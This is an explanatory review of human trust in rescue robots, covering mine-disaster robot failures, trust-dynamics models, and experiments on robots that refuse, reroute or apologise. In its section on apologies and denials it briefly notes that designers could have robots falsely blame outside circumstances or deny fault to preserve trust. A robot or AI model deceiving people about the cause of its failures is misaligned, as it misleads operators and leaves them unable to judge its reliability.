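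Real emergencies could hardly ever provide enough evidence to satisfy this participant. By the rule of three, a crew would need to see about 300 consecutive missions without a failure. Bakzadeh and colleagues write that the United States has had only a few underground mine disasters in the past decade, so the evidence would have to come from trials.

Another participant required much less evidence, and thought that rescuers need not verify a robot "once it has a history" and should use it after a successful mission. A robot that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first mission, so a crew that followed this advice could go from undertrust to overtrust in a day.

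The study can't show how common these views are. The researchers recruited one participant by convenience sampling and the rest through recommendations, which suits a small profession but tends to reach people who know one another. The participants also described what they would want from a robot, but nobody observed them using one.

### Sago, Crandall Canyon and Beaconsfield

Bakzadeh and colleagues attribute the participants' distrust to robot failures in earlier disasters. The participants don't name those disasters in their published remarks, so the researchers partly inferred the connection, but robots did have a poor record in mines.

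On 2 January 2006, an explosion at the Sago Mine in West Virginia trapped 13 miners, and 12 of them died. Rescuers took two days to reach them, mainly because of carbon monoxide and methane rather than debris. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had a bomb-disposal robot, V2, that its manufacturer had adapted for explosive air. According to MSHA's *Sago Mine Rescue Effort*, the robot was in Tennessee for repairs, and the agency interrupted the repairs to get it to the mine. It then had trouble moving and measuring the air, and the rescuers set it aside without losing any time.

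Accounts of the failure differ. The Associated Press blamed mud in *Mine robot bogged down in mud in West Virginia rescue* (2006). Murphy and colleagues write that the robot travelled about 700 metres, nearly a quarter of the way to the miners, before it got stuck on rails, and that its communications cable stayed intact. Bakzadeh and colleagues write that the cable tangled and the robot lost power within the first 12 metres. These versions should lead to different levels of trust, because a robot that can drive 700 metres into a mine might be useful on a clearer route, while one that fails near the entrance is useless almost everywhere. Rescuers can't judge how far to trust the robot if they learn about it from a wrong account.

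The Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed on 6 August 2007, killing six miners, and a further collapse ten days later killed three rescuers. The search depended on boreholes drilled from the surface. Cleaner's *deep reconnaissance* (2008), in a trade magazine for the sewer industry, reports that rescuers wanted a robot that could descend through a hole nine inches wide and then crawl 300 feet. The engineers had to improvise one. It travelled at most seven feet along the mine floor, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*, and its cameras showed little but rock and mud. The crew left it in the mine overnight, the borehole shifted, and the robot got permanently stuck 52 feet below the surface. The Los Angeles Times' *Camera gets stuck in mine hole* reported that on another attempt, a robotic camera stopped 10 feet short of its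 target and the crew pulled it back. Bakzadeh and colleagues also describe a robot failure at Crandall Canyon, which they attribute to dust on the sensors and unstable ground, but that robot came from a Defense Department office and may be a different machine.

When the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania partly collapsed in April 2006, the Australian Centre for Field Robotics offered a robot, but it never entered the mine. Bakzadeh and colleagues report that the tunnels were too cramped and irregular for it. Rescuers brought two trapped miners out alive after two weeks.

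### Were the rescuers right to distrust them?

Distrust of these machines seems well calibrated. A robot also failed at New Zealand's Pike River mine in 2010, which makes three failures in three attempts, not counting Beaconsfield. The method that gave a crew's estimate after 60 successes gives an estimated success rate of 20 per cent after three failures and no successes. That estimate is very uncertain, because a robot that succeeds 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of 20, and because the machines and mines differed. Still, rescuers had better evidence for expecting the next robot to get stuck than engineers had for expecting it to work.

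The robots' builders often agreed. CRASAR had helped at two mine disasters in 2007 and was asked to help at two others, but "the technology wasn't there", according to CRASAR's *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters*. Robin Murphy, who directed CRASAR, told Communications of the ACM that developers often test robots in unrealistically easy laboratories, without dirt, steep slopes or metal structures that block radio signals.

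Distrust of "anything electronic" is much harder to defend. Mine rescue teams already depend on gas detectors for their lives, and those are usually electronic. A rescuer who trusts a detector in her hand but distrusts the same detector on a robot may have a good reason, such as doubt about the robot's position or its radio link, but that doubt justifies distrusting only the position or the link. In Lee and See's terms, distrust of everything electronic has very poor specificity.

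Expecting a robot to fail does not always justify leaving it behind. After the Pike River failure, CRASAR's *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010) pointed out that robots can fail in many ways but one success could save 29 lives, the number of miners missing. If a robot had a 2 per cent chance of making the difference between rescuing all of them and losing them all, sending it would save 0.58 lives on average. A commander could therefore be right to send a robot she was almost certain would fail, as long as it didn't delay her crew or risk igniting the gas.

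The roboticist Red Whittaker believed there was such an opportunity at Sago. Human teams had to advance, stop and set up communications again and again, he said in an account from Carnegie Mellon University, whereas a robot "might have driven quickly and uneventfully to the trapped miners". His argument is plausible because the main obstacle was poisonous air, which wouldn't have harmed a robot. But he was developing mine robots himself, and he was imagining a better machine than the one that did go in, which got stuck.

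Nobody can test his claim now, which is a general problem with undertrust. A crew that relies on a bad robot can learn from the robot's failures, but a crew that refuses a good one never sees the successes it missed, so its distrust can last for years.

### Robots that add to the work

A crew may believe a robot works and still leave it behind because it is too much trouble. MSHA's V2 weighs more than 1,200 pounds and stands over four feet tall, which keeps it out of low or collapsed tunnels. Its fibre-optic cable can break if it catches on debris or falls under the tracks. Bakzadeh and colleagues report that at Sago, one operator couldn't drive the robot and keep track of where it was at the same time. One of their participants complained that robots are so slow that he has to send people in anyway as time runs out.

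At the World Trade Center in 2001, rescue workers used only the most portable, rugged and user-friendly of the 17 types of robot available, according to Murphy and colleagues. They were selective about which robots they used rather than distrustful of robots in general. The trainees in the German nuclear exercise tired quickly as they steered through narrow camera views, and they would probably have chosen the same way.

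When American officials asked mine rescue teams what they wanted, the teams asked for a machine to take over some of their heavy labour. According to Trevits and colleagues, it should carry at least 1,000 pounds of supplies or injured miners, move at a brisk walking pace, supply power to tools such as a chainsaw, and be quiet enough for the team to hear one another. The resulting vehicle, known as the "Mule", runs by remote control and makes no decisions of its own, so rescuers don't have to trust its judgement. They seem more willing to accept a robot that carries their equipment than one that gives them directions.

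More autonomy could reduce the work of steering a robot, but it also requires more trust. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why emergency services still used mostly remote-controlled robots: automated skills were much less reliable than people, and the services did not accept full autonomy. These reasons are hard to separate, since poor reliability is a good reason not to accept full autonomy.

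Crews may have other reasons to steer a robot themselves. After Katrina, responders had small aircraft that could follow a preset route, but they preferred to direct the flights, according to Murphy and colleagues. A preset route is a poor way to search if the pilot wants to turn back for a second look at a rooftop. An observer who counted only the hours of autonomous flight would have mistaken this preference for undertrust.

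### Distance and blame

Operators in high-consequence environments often work with robots they can't see, and people tend to trust such robots less than ones in the same room. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*, cite a 2008 study by Bainbridge and colleagues for this effect and add that intermittent communications make trust harder to establish. When an underwater robot starts to spiral upwards, its operator may not know whether it is malfunctioning or surfacing for a satellite fix.

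Hastie and colleagues tried to build trust in remote robots by giving people a robot assistant to talk to. They recruited 25 people on a university campus to deal with a simulated emergency on an oil rig within three minutes. Participants chose which robots to send and where in one session, and only approved the assistant's proposals in the other. Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions. However, the median error rate people expected from the assistant was 10 per cent among those who began by approving proposals and 20 per cent among those who began by giving the orders.

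This is weak evidence that handing over control early builds trust. The difference appeared on one of 14 questionnaire items, and the published test statistic is too large for 25 separate answers, so the researchers apparently counted each person twice. They also warn that experts might prefer to keep control throughout. A mine rescuer has more reason to keep it because she is accountable for the outcome.

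Accountability can lead a commander to refuse a robot even when her trust in it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a robot is right 96 per cent of the time and a person 95 per cent, an error causes a loss of 1,000, and both options take the same effort. The expected loss is 40 with the robot and 50 with the person, so she should use the robot. But if she expects to be questioned about leaving the decision to a machine, blame may add 300 to her own loss from a robot's error. Her expected loss with the robot is then 52 (0.04 × 1,300), so she will refuse it. More information about the robot's accuracy would not change her mind, but a rule that protected her when she used it properly might. The studies of mine rescue did not measure fear of blame, so it is unclear how often such fear leads commanders to refuse robots.

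### A human and a robot giving the same directions

People may trust a robot less than a human even when both give the same information. Spenceley and Mehta (*When robots reshape teams*, 2026) tested this with teams searching a virtual building for victims. Each team had two participants. The mission commander led the search and recorded victims, and the safety officer watched gas levels and judged which rooms were safe. A third member, the navigator, suggested directions when asked. In some of the three-minute searches the navigator was a researcher posing as a participant, and in others it was a virtual robot. The researcher and the robot used the same set of prompts.

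Mission commanders trusted the robot navigator less than the human one (d = 0.69, usually considered a medium to large difference in psychology). Safety officers showed no clear difference in trust, perhaps because they dealt mainly with the commander. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of half a victim per search.

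The commanders asked the robot for directions about as often as they asked the human, so their lower trust did not clearly reduce their reliance. Frequent requests may simply show reliance, although Spenceley and Mehta had treated them as a sign of distrust. Teams did pause for about six seconds with the robot, compared with one second with the human. The paper describes these pauses in one place as silence and in another as stopping to discuss what to do, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect confusion or careful checking.

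Both participants also wore electrode caps that recorded their brain rhythms. One measure was the strength of the theta rhythm, which repeats four to seven times a second. Researchers associate theta at the front of the head with mental effort, and theta above and behind the ear with thinking about other people. Commanders had weaker theta at one site near the right ear when they worked with the robot, which Spenceley and Mehta interpret as a change in social thinking. They found no sign that the robot reduced mental effort.

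The other measure, synchrony, is how consistently two people's brain rhythms keep the same time lag, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was slightly higher with the robot at a few sites, rising from 0.379 to 0.390 in one case. Teams with more synchrony overall found fewer victims. The researchers suggest that the two people were working harder to coordinate, but the pair might also have been reacting separately to the same confusing scene.

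These brain results need to be replicated before anyone builds on them. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they compared synchrony at all 32 electrode sites in four frequency bands and in the combined signal, chance alone would produce about eight significant differences, in either direction. They report six, all showing higher synchrony with the robot. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of teams. Its 42 participants make 21 pairs, but its breakdown by sex adds up to 22.

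The participants were young adults with an average age of 24, not a working rescue crew, and no one's life was at risk. A researcher controlled the robot from behind a curtain, and some participants may have guessed this. If they did, their lower trust was partly a response to the experiment. Even if they didn't, the result shows a bias in favour of the human but not which navigator they misjudged. They might have trusted the robot about the right amount and the human too much.

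### Who doubts a robot's warning

People also differ in how readily they trust the same robot. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), Lin, Panganiban and colleagues had 118 psychology students play a soldier checking a city route ahead of a motorcade. At each of 24 stops, the students looked at a street for about 20 seconds before a robot reported whether the street was safe or threatening. For half the students, the robot used physical evidence, such as chemicals or the shape of a weapon in an X-ray image. For the rest, it judged people's emotions and intentions from cues such as breathing and posture.

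Students trusted the reports less if they disliked the idea of interacting with robots. They also trusted them less if they believed that automation either works perfectly or not at all, which resembles the mine rescuer's view of a one per cent failure rate. Some attitudes mattered much more when the robot was judging people. A general willingness to rely on robots explained about 19 per cent of the variation in trust among students whose robot judged people, but less than 1 per cent among those whose robot used physical evidence. People may rely more on their general opinion of robots when they can't easily imagine how the machine reaches its answer.

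The students felt more anxious in streets with broken windows and angry people, but the more anxious students trusted the robot about as much as the others did. Trust depended much more on whether the robot's report matched what they could see. It averaged about 4 on a five-point scale when the robot called a dangerous-looking street threatening or a peaceful one safe, and about 2.5 when the report contradicted the scene.

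Lin and colleagues consider this pattern broadly rational, and it is rational as a judgement of whether the robot is right. But a robot's sensors are most useful when they detect something that people can't see. Suppose 5 per cent of peaceful-looking streets hide a threat, and the robot detects 90 per cent of threats and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe streets. When it reports a threat in such a street, the chance that the threat is real is only 32 per cent. A soldier can reasonably doubt the warning but would be reckless to wave the motorcade through. The students never learned whether the robot's reports were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whose trust was well calibrated.

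### Why volunteers follow and crews hold back

The participants in the staged fire followed a robot that had just lost its way, while experienced mine rescuers doubt robots they have never used. The participants had spent only a few minutes with their robot and knew little about how robots fail. Rescuers have heard stories of robots getting stuck on rails and in boreholes. They can also do the job without a robot, whereas someone in a smoky corridor may not see another way out.

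Volunteers also risk much less than rescuers. They can assume that a university won't let them get hurt, and they won't have to explain a bad decision to anyone's family. A rescuer who believes a false gas reading could die, and her commander would have to answer for her death. Danger can give an office worker a reason to follow the first guide who offers a way out, but it can give a rescuer who is still outside the mine a reason to wait for better evidence.

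Some of the contrast comes from how researchers study each group. They recorded what volunteers did in the evacuation experiments, but what professionals said in the mine study. The volunteers might have expressed doubts about guide robots if interviewed beforehand, and a sceptical rescuer might follow a robot in thick smoke. Professionals with relevant experience are also hard to find. Bakzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15 per cent of certified American mine rescuers have worked in a real disaster. Students are plentiful, so most experiments use participants who will never operate a rescue robot.

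The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Spenceley and Mehta's volunteers trusted a robot less than a human who gave the same advice, and the professional soldiers in Kuwait acted on the Patriot's false classification. The Patriot was standard equipment, whereas the mine robots were mostly prototypes or improvised machines that outsiders brought to an emergency, and the crews' own procedures worked without them. Professionals may therefore trust a machine too little when it is unfamiliar and too much once it is part of their routine.

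## How trust falls and recovers during a mission

A firefighter has to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar rover before she has seen it search a room. Her trust may grow as it searches rooms correctly, drop when it misses someone or stops responding, and partly recover once it works again. Researchers have tracked these changes in staged searches, games and simulations, where they can pause to ask participants how much they trust the robot.

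### First impressions

Swift trust is the provisional trust within a team formed on the spot. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer named it in their 1996 work on temporary groups. Members assume that the others are competent and share their goal, and revise that assumption as they learn more.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) studies how people form swift trust in robots. It draws on an account by Haring and colleagues, in which swift trust depends on the surroundings, the person's general readiness to trust, the robot's appearance and what the person already believes about such robots or their supplier.

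Their evidence comes from the two-rover experiment that Webb and Hunt describe, for which the researchers recruited visitors at a public venue in Bristol. One participant expected the rovers to do well because the university wouldn't have brought people in if it thought the rovers might fail. Another thought they looked well made, like "little Mars Rovers". A third dismissed them as "just some toys". Some participants believed that one rover was much faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and nearly the same speed. Two researchers were driving the rovers by remote control, but no participant voiced any suspicion of this.

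### Why one failure can outweigh several successes

Once the robot starts work, people begin to base their trust on its record instead of their first impression. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this process with the Beta distribution, which also gave the crew's estimate of a rover's reliability after 60 trials. That estimate gave each success and failure equal weight. Guo and Yang allow the weights to differ because earlier experiments had found that failures usually change people's trust more than successes do.

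One model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. A success adds a fixed amount s to α, and a failure adds a fixed amount f to β. The person's predicted trust is α/(α + β).

Suppose a firefighter starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so her trust is 60 per cent. Let s = 20 and f = 50, values Guo and Yang use in an illustration.

| What the rover has done | α | β | Predicted trust |
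|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **Searched five rooms correctly** | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| **Missed someone in the sixth** | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| **Searched five more correctly** | 260 | 90 | 74% |
| **Searched another five correctly** | 360 | 90 | 80% |

The single miss cancels four-fifths of the trust the rover gained in five rooms, and the rover needs ten more correct rooms to make up the loss. A second miss after those ten rooms would lower her trust only to 72 per cent, half the drop of the first. As her experience grows, each new event changes her trust less, so it gradually settles.

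In this model, a success can affect her trust more than a failure if she already expects the rover to fail, because she would learn little from another failure. If she started with α = 20 and β = 80, a success would raise her trust from 20 to 33 per cent, while a failure would lower it only to 13 per cent.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats. People could see only one task at a time, so they had to decide how much to rely on the drones' automatic threat alerts, which were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 rounds. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. But the researchers had removed information about people's behaviour from the older models to make the comparison fair. Their model also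 needed each person's ratings from the first ten rounds and an update every ten rounds after that.

Most participants followed the expected pattern, but some didn't. Guo and Yang call people whose trust kept swinging "oscillators", and people whose trust stayed low throughout "disbelievers". Four participants almost always reported very low trust, so a commander can't count on a robot's good record to win everyone over eventually.

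The model also implies that people who give failures extra weight will never trust a robot as much as its record warrants. If the robot's reliability is r, trust settles at rs/(rs + (1 − r)f). With gains of s = 20 and f = 50, trust settles at 78 per cent for a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time, and at 48 per cent for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. Trust matches reliability only if s and f are equal. The serious harm a miss can cause is a reason to check more rooms, but it doesn't make the rover any less reliable.

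However, a rating of 78 per cent may not mean that someone expects 78 successes in 100, so the gap could partly reflect how people use the scale. Guo and Yang also assume that the person learns at once whether the robot succeeded, and that the robot's ability stays the same. In a fire, the crew may not find out about a missed person until hours later, and thickening smoke can make the rover perform worse from one room to the next. A real firefighter might therefore keep gaining trust in a rover that has already failed.

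Trust can also change through other people's experience. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams with several people and robots, draws partly on online reputation systems, which let buyers judge sellers they have never dealt with. Similarly, a captain who hears over the radio that a rover missed something may lose trust in it without having used it.

### When two rovers stopped answering

People can lose trust in a robot even when it makes no wrong decisions. In the Bristol experiment, 22 participants, including one police officer and one firefighter, imagined checking a burnt building for gas leaks. Each carried a tablet and scanned codes that represented gas valves. Half of the codes indicated a damaged pipe, and the participant then had to call one of the rovers and wait while it also inspected the pipe.

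For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem and then displayed "Robot is unavailable" whenever the person called. Average trust in this group, measured by questionnaire, fell from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, but a drop of that size could be chance in a group of 11. The other group finished significantly higher, at 81.1 per cent. The interruption therefore left people with less trust than they would otherwise have had, but it is less certain that it lowered their trust from its starting level.

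People whose rovers went silent sent each rover about 18 messages on average, compared with five to seven in the other group. They also did more of the inspections they could do alone, but they completed about as many joint inspections as the other group because they went back to finish them when the rovers responded again. Their reliance recovered even though their trust was lower, perhaps because they had no other way to do those inspections.

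Lower trust was a sensible response to this experience. The average session in this group lasted about eight and a half minutes, so the rovers were out of contact for more than a third of that time. One participant would return only to "half trust" because they now knew that a robot could "suddenly cut out for a large period of time". Full trust would have been less accurate, as nobody had explained or fixed the problem.

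In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to investigate whether a loss of trust is visible in how people move. Ultrasound beacons tracked the participant's hard hat and both rovers. When a rover was within two metres of the participant, the researchers compared the speeds of the two using cross-approximate entropy, which is higher when two patterns of movement are less alike. They then compared this measure before and after the interruption.

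People whose coordination with the blue rover declined more also lost more trust, with a correlation of −0.65 between the change in entropy and the change in trust. The correlation for the red rover was −0.42 and not statistically significant. Most participants had worked more with the blue rover, which happened to set off in the direction they were going. When communications never failed, changes in movement were not significantly related to changes in trust.

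This is weak evidence for a link. Only ten people in the interrupted group had usable tracking data, so the true correlation with the blue rover could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about −0.9. The researchers also tested four correlations. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would appear significant.

The cause is also unclear. Webb and Hunt later suggested that damaged trust made people coordinate less well with the rovers, and that moving together might build trust. But Webb and colleagues point out that people may just find it hard to get back into rhythm with a robot after three minutes apart. If the link between trust and coordination is real, a computer could detect falling trust without interrupting an operator to ask. It would have to allow for the many other reasons a firefighter crawling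 through smoke might fall out of step with a rover.

### A robot that declines to help

A robot may also refuse a request because it has something more urgent to do. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot partner. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot declined for 30 seconds because it was leading another character out of the building.

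The robot told 19 players only "I'm busy." The other 19 learned that it had to help someone evacuate first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game.

| | Just before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| **Explanation** | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust. But by the end of the game, players who had received it had regained nearly all of their lost trust, while the others had regained about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and only then consider the reason for it. Guo and Yang's model would not predict the difference between the groups, since the robot's later record was the same in both. The explanation seems to have changed how players interpreted that record. Players who knew about the evacuation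 could treat the refusal as an exception, while those who had only heard "I'm busy" had to wonder when the robot would refuse again.

On a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without an explanation and by 5.8 points with one. These drops are almost the same size, but the researchers treat them as further evidence that explaining helped, because the first was just statistically significant and the second was not. The case for the explanation therefore depends mainly on the single question players answered during the game, and on separate questions about the robot's integrity and teamwork, where ratings rose with the explanation and fell without it.

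The groups were small, and the players were in no danger. Players also needed the robot for some fires, so the experiment can't show whether a refusal would have made them rely on it less. In a real fire, 30 seconds without help could be fatal, and a good reason for the delay might not restore a firefighter's trust.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

In a military scenario, explaining an unexpected action prevented the loss of trust altogether. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, had 82 people, mostly university students, follow a virtual four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot led them over a bridge. On the main mission, the river had dried up and the robot found a faster way across, so it turned off the planned route without asking. The participants couldn't see the river from where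 it turned.

Half of the participants had a silent robot. The other half had a robot that gave regular spoken updates and explained its change of route as it turned. Trust fell in the silent group and stayed steady in the other, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not noticeably increase participants' workload.

The mission's outcome mattered at least as much. Half of the participants in each group read that the shortcut got them there two minutes early. The others read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. Trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, whether or not the robot had explained itself. The robot had made the same decision in both cases, and the researchers had assigned the ending. One bad crossing is some evidence that the robot misjudges riverbeds, but people often judge a decision too much by how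 it turned out.

The participants who received spoken updates heard them in a human-sounding voice, and the voice alone could have raised their trust. Kox and colleagues consider this unlikely because the updates made no difference during training, when everything went to plan.

The timing of the explanation may partly account for the difference from the firefighting game. Both robots explained themselves immediately, but the military robot had not yet left anyone worse off, and it claimed to be helping the participant arrive sooner. The robot in the game left the player facing a fire while it helped somebody else.

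### Failures of ability and apparent disloyalty

A rover may miss a person in thick smoke because it isn't able to detect them. It may also ignore a call because it is helping someone else, which may seem disloyal even though the rover's ability is intact and it may be doing exactly what the captain would want. A firefighter who can't see what the rover is doing may not be able to tell these cases apart.

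People can also change their minds about which kind of failure they are seeing. One participant in Bristol first thought the silent rovers had a signal problem or were busy with another task. After three or four unanswered calls, the participant began "to wonder whether there was an integrity issue". Others called the rovers rude or selfish, while some assumed they were doing something more important. All these people had read the same message on the tablet, which gave no reason.

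Explanations helped after the refusal and the detour but had no significant effect in *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024), in which 54 people searched houses in virtual reality with a robot that failed through lack of ability. This may be because an explanation can show that behaviour that seemed disloyal was reasonable, but it can't make a robot more capable. None of these experiments compared both kinds of failure, so differences in the tasks could also explain the pattern.

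Trust may be hardest to repair after a robot admits real disloyalty. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, summarised by Webb and colleagues, a robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave one of several explanations. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. This could tempt designers to have robots blame outside circumstances even when those were not the cause.

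### Apologies, denials and promises

Most research on trust repair compares apologies, explanations, denials and promises. The results are mixed, partly because these categories overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages.

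Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared messages that a robot gave after failures in a simulated hospital: a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, and a denial. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent the robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time on its own. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate whether their trust was high or low in each round.

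| After this event | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure, then a denial** | 88% | 0% |
| **Failure, then a short explanation** | 83% | 0% |
| **Failure, then a long explanation** | 74% | 10% |
| **Failure, then an apology and promise** | 67% | 4% |
| **Success** | 100% | 21% |

Denial best preserved the trust people already had, and a long explanation best restored trust they had lost. A single success restored lost trust more often than any message did. However, the analysis covered only 16 people. Even if they had all sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or roughly 60 times for each message, so small differences between the messages may be due to chance.

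Judging by the points participants could earn, keeping their trust high does not seem to have helped them. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it by hand earned 30. Sending the robot therefore earned 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering it, and would have been the better choice only if it had succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. Yet people with high trust sent it in nearly every round. They may have been willing to give up points to save effort, but the researchers had asked them to score as highly as possible. By keeping people's trust high, a denial also led them to keep making the choice that earned fewer points on average.

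Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame away from a robot at fault. They see no ethical problem in a true denial, such as a robot reporting that nobody was there to receive the medicine. Denials also don't work reliably. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in some experiments, apologies in which the robot accepted the blame worked better than denials, and a denial could be worse than saying nothing.

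*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure at all. Unless someone has fixed the fault, a robot will probably break such a promise. For example, a rover that gets one room in ten wrong has an 88 per cent chance of making another mistake within the next twenty rooms. In the hospital experiment, a robot with a new name appeared in every round, so participants never saw whether any of them kept its promise.

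Words also seem to repair some beliefs about a robot better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology largely restored people's opinion of how the robot communicated but only partly restored their belief in its competence. This is arguably appropriate, since an apology is evidence that the robot communicates well, not that it will succeed next time. Even the partial effect fades after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises over a series of failures, and none restored trust to its original level.

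### A simulation with an unreliable robot

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. In an agent-based simulation, a program creates many characters, gives them rules of behaviour and records what happens when they interact. Kalluri simulated teams of five people and five robots for about 33 hours of working time, under five sets of conditions. Final trust was highest, at 73 out of 100, in the team whose robots were only 40 per cent reliable, and lowest in the team with the most reliable robots.

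Kalluri concludes that working with an unreliable robot for a long time can inflate trust. However, the teams started with different levels of trust.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreliable robot** | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| **Baseline** | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| **High workload** | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| **Optimal** | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
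| **Trust recovery** | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

The unreliable robots gained the least trust, and the most reliable ones gained the most. The final ranking largely reflects the starting values Kalluri chose. The scenarios also differed in how much the robots explained and communicated, so reliability may not account for all of the remaining differences.

It is still odd that trust rose in robots that failed more often than they succeeded, because in the program a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Something else must have raised trust, probably the robots' regular messages to the people around them. Real people might respond to such messages in the same way, or they might come to resent updates from a machine that keeps failing. The simulation can't show which, because its characters react as Kalluri programmed them to.

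Kalluri compared the simulation with a meta-analysis of experiments on real people, testing whether each of eight factors, such as reliability and the person's experience, was linked to trust about as strongly as in the experiments. Four of the eight matched. Even a perfect match would not have confirmed the simulation's hour-to-hour changes in trust, because the meta-analysis doesn't cover them.

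Guo and Yang's model predicts nearly the opposite. With gains of 20 and 50, trust in a robot that is right 40 per cent of the time should eventually settle at 21 per cent, however high it was at first. Researchers could test the two predictions by leading some real people to expect a good robot and others a bad one, giving both groups the same poor robot, and following them long enough to see whether their trust converges.

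## Ways to keep trust accurate before and during a mission

A crew can correct its trust most easily before a mission, when a robot's mistakes harm nobody and there is time to investigate them. Once the mission starts, any correction takes the crew's attention away from the emergency. To manage trust throughout, Webb and Hunt propose that crews train and agree on rules beforehand, that people and computers track trust during the mission, and that the team review the record afterwards.

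### Training that includes failures

Webb and Hunt want crews to learn how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They call this "trust priming" and mostly expect it to raise trust, but it should lower the trust of anyone who expects too much of the robot. Their example is a rescuer who imagines the robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it only repeats a simple cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

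Failures may not happen in training unless trainers arrange for them. A rover that finds 99 per cent of people in light smoke has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten trials without a miss. If it finds 70 per cent of people in thick smoke, it has a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one in ten trials. Trainers should therefore include trials in thick smoke, and show the crew whom the rover missed and why.

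Early failures can also influence people too much. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) found in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that people who received poor route suggestions in the first three minutes of a simulated 12-minute drone search rejected more of the good ones throughout the mission. Nobody had told these participants that the quality of the suggestions would vary. A trainer can explain each failure and follow it with enough successes for the crew to learn which conditions cause failures.

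Operators also need to learn their own limits. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, trained 20 people for 20 to 25 minutes to drive a robot through a simulated disaster area. Before the experiment, each person had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. During the course, sensor noise disrupted the robot's navigation and a second task distracted the operator. Participants learned when the robot drove badly and when they did, which they needed to know to decide whether they or the robot should drive.

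A briefing can add evidence from tasks that the crew has no time to watch. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives people a robot's estimated success rate, its likely way of failing and its record on a similar task. In one example, a robot that has to put a drink can in a basket estimates a 60 per cent chance of success and may drop the can on the counter. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts to move an aubergine from a sink to a pot. Knowing how the robot tends to fail tells people what to watch for. The record is weaker evidence, because seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, and results with an aubergine may not carry over to a can.

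### Agreeing on who decides

Stress may make a firefighter forget her rover's record just when she needs it. A crew can reduce this risk by turning the record into rules beforehand. Webb and Hunt call these rules a "concept of operations" and want them to cover when the robot must report uncertainty and when control should change.

For example, a crew might let the rover mark rooms "clear" in light smoke, but have it mark them "unconfirmed" in thick smoke until someone looks inside. The firefighter then doesn't have to recall the rover's detection rates at the door. The rule still depends on the rover measuring the smoke correctly, and it covers only the weaknesses that testing revealed.

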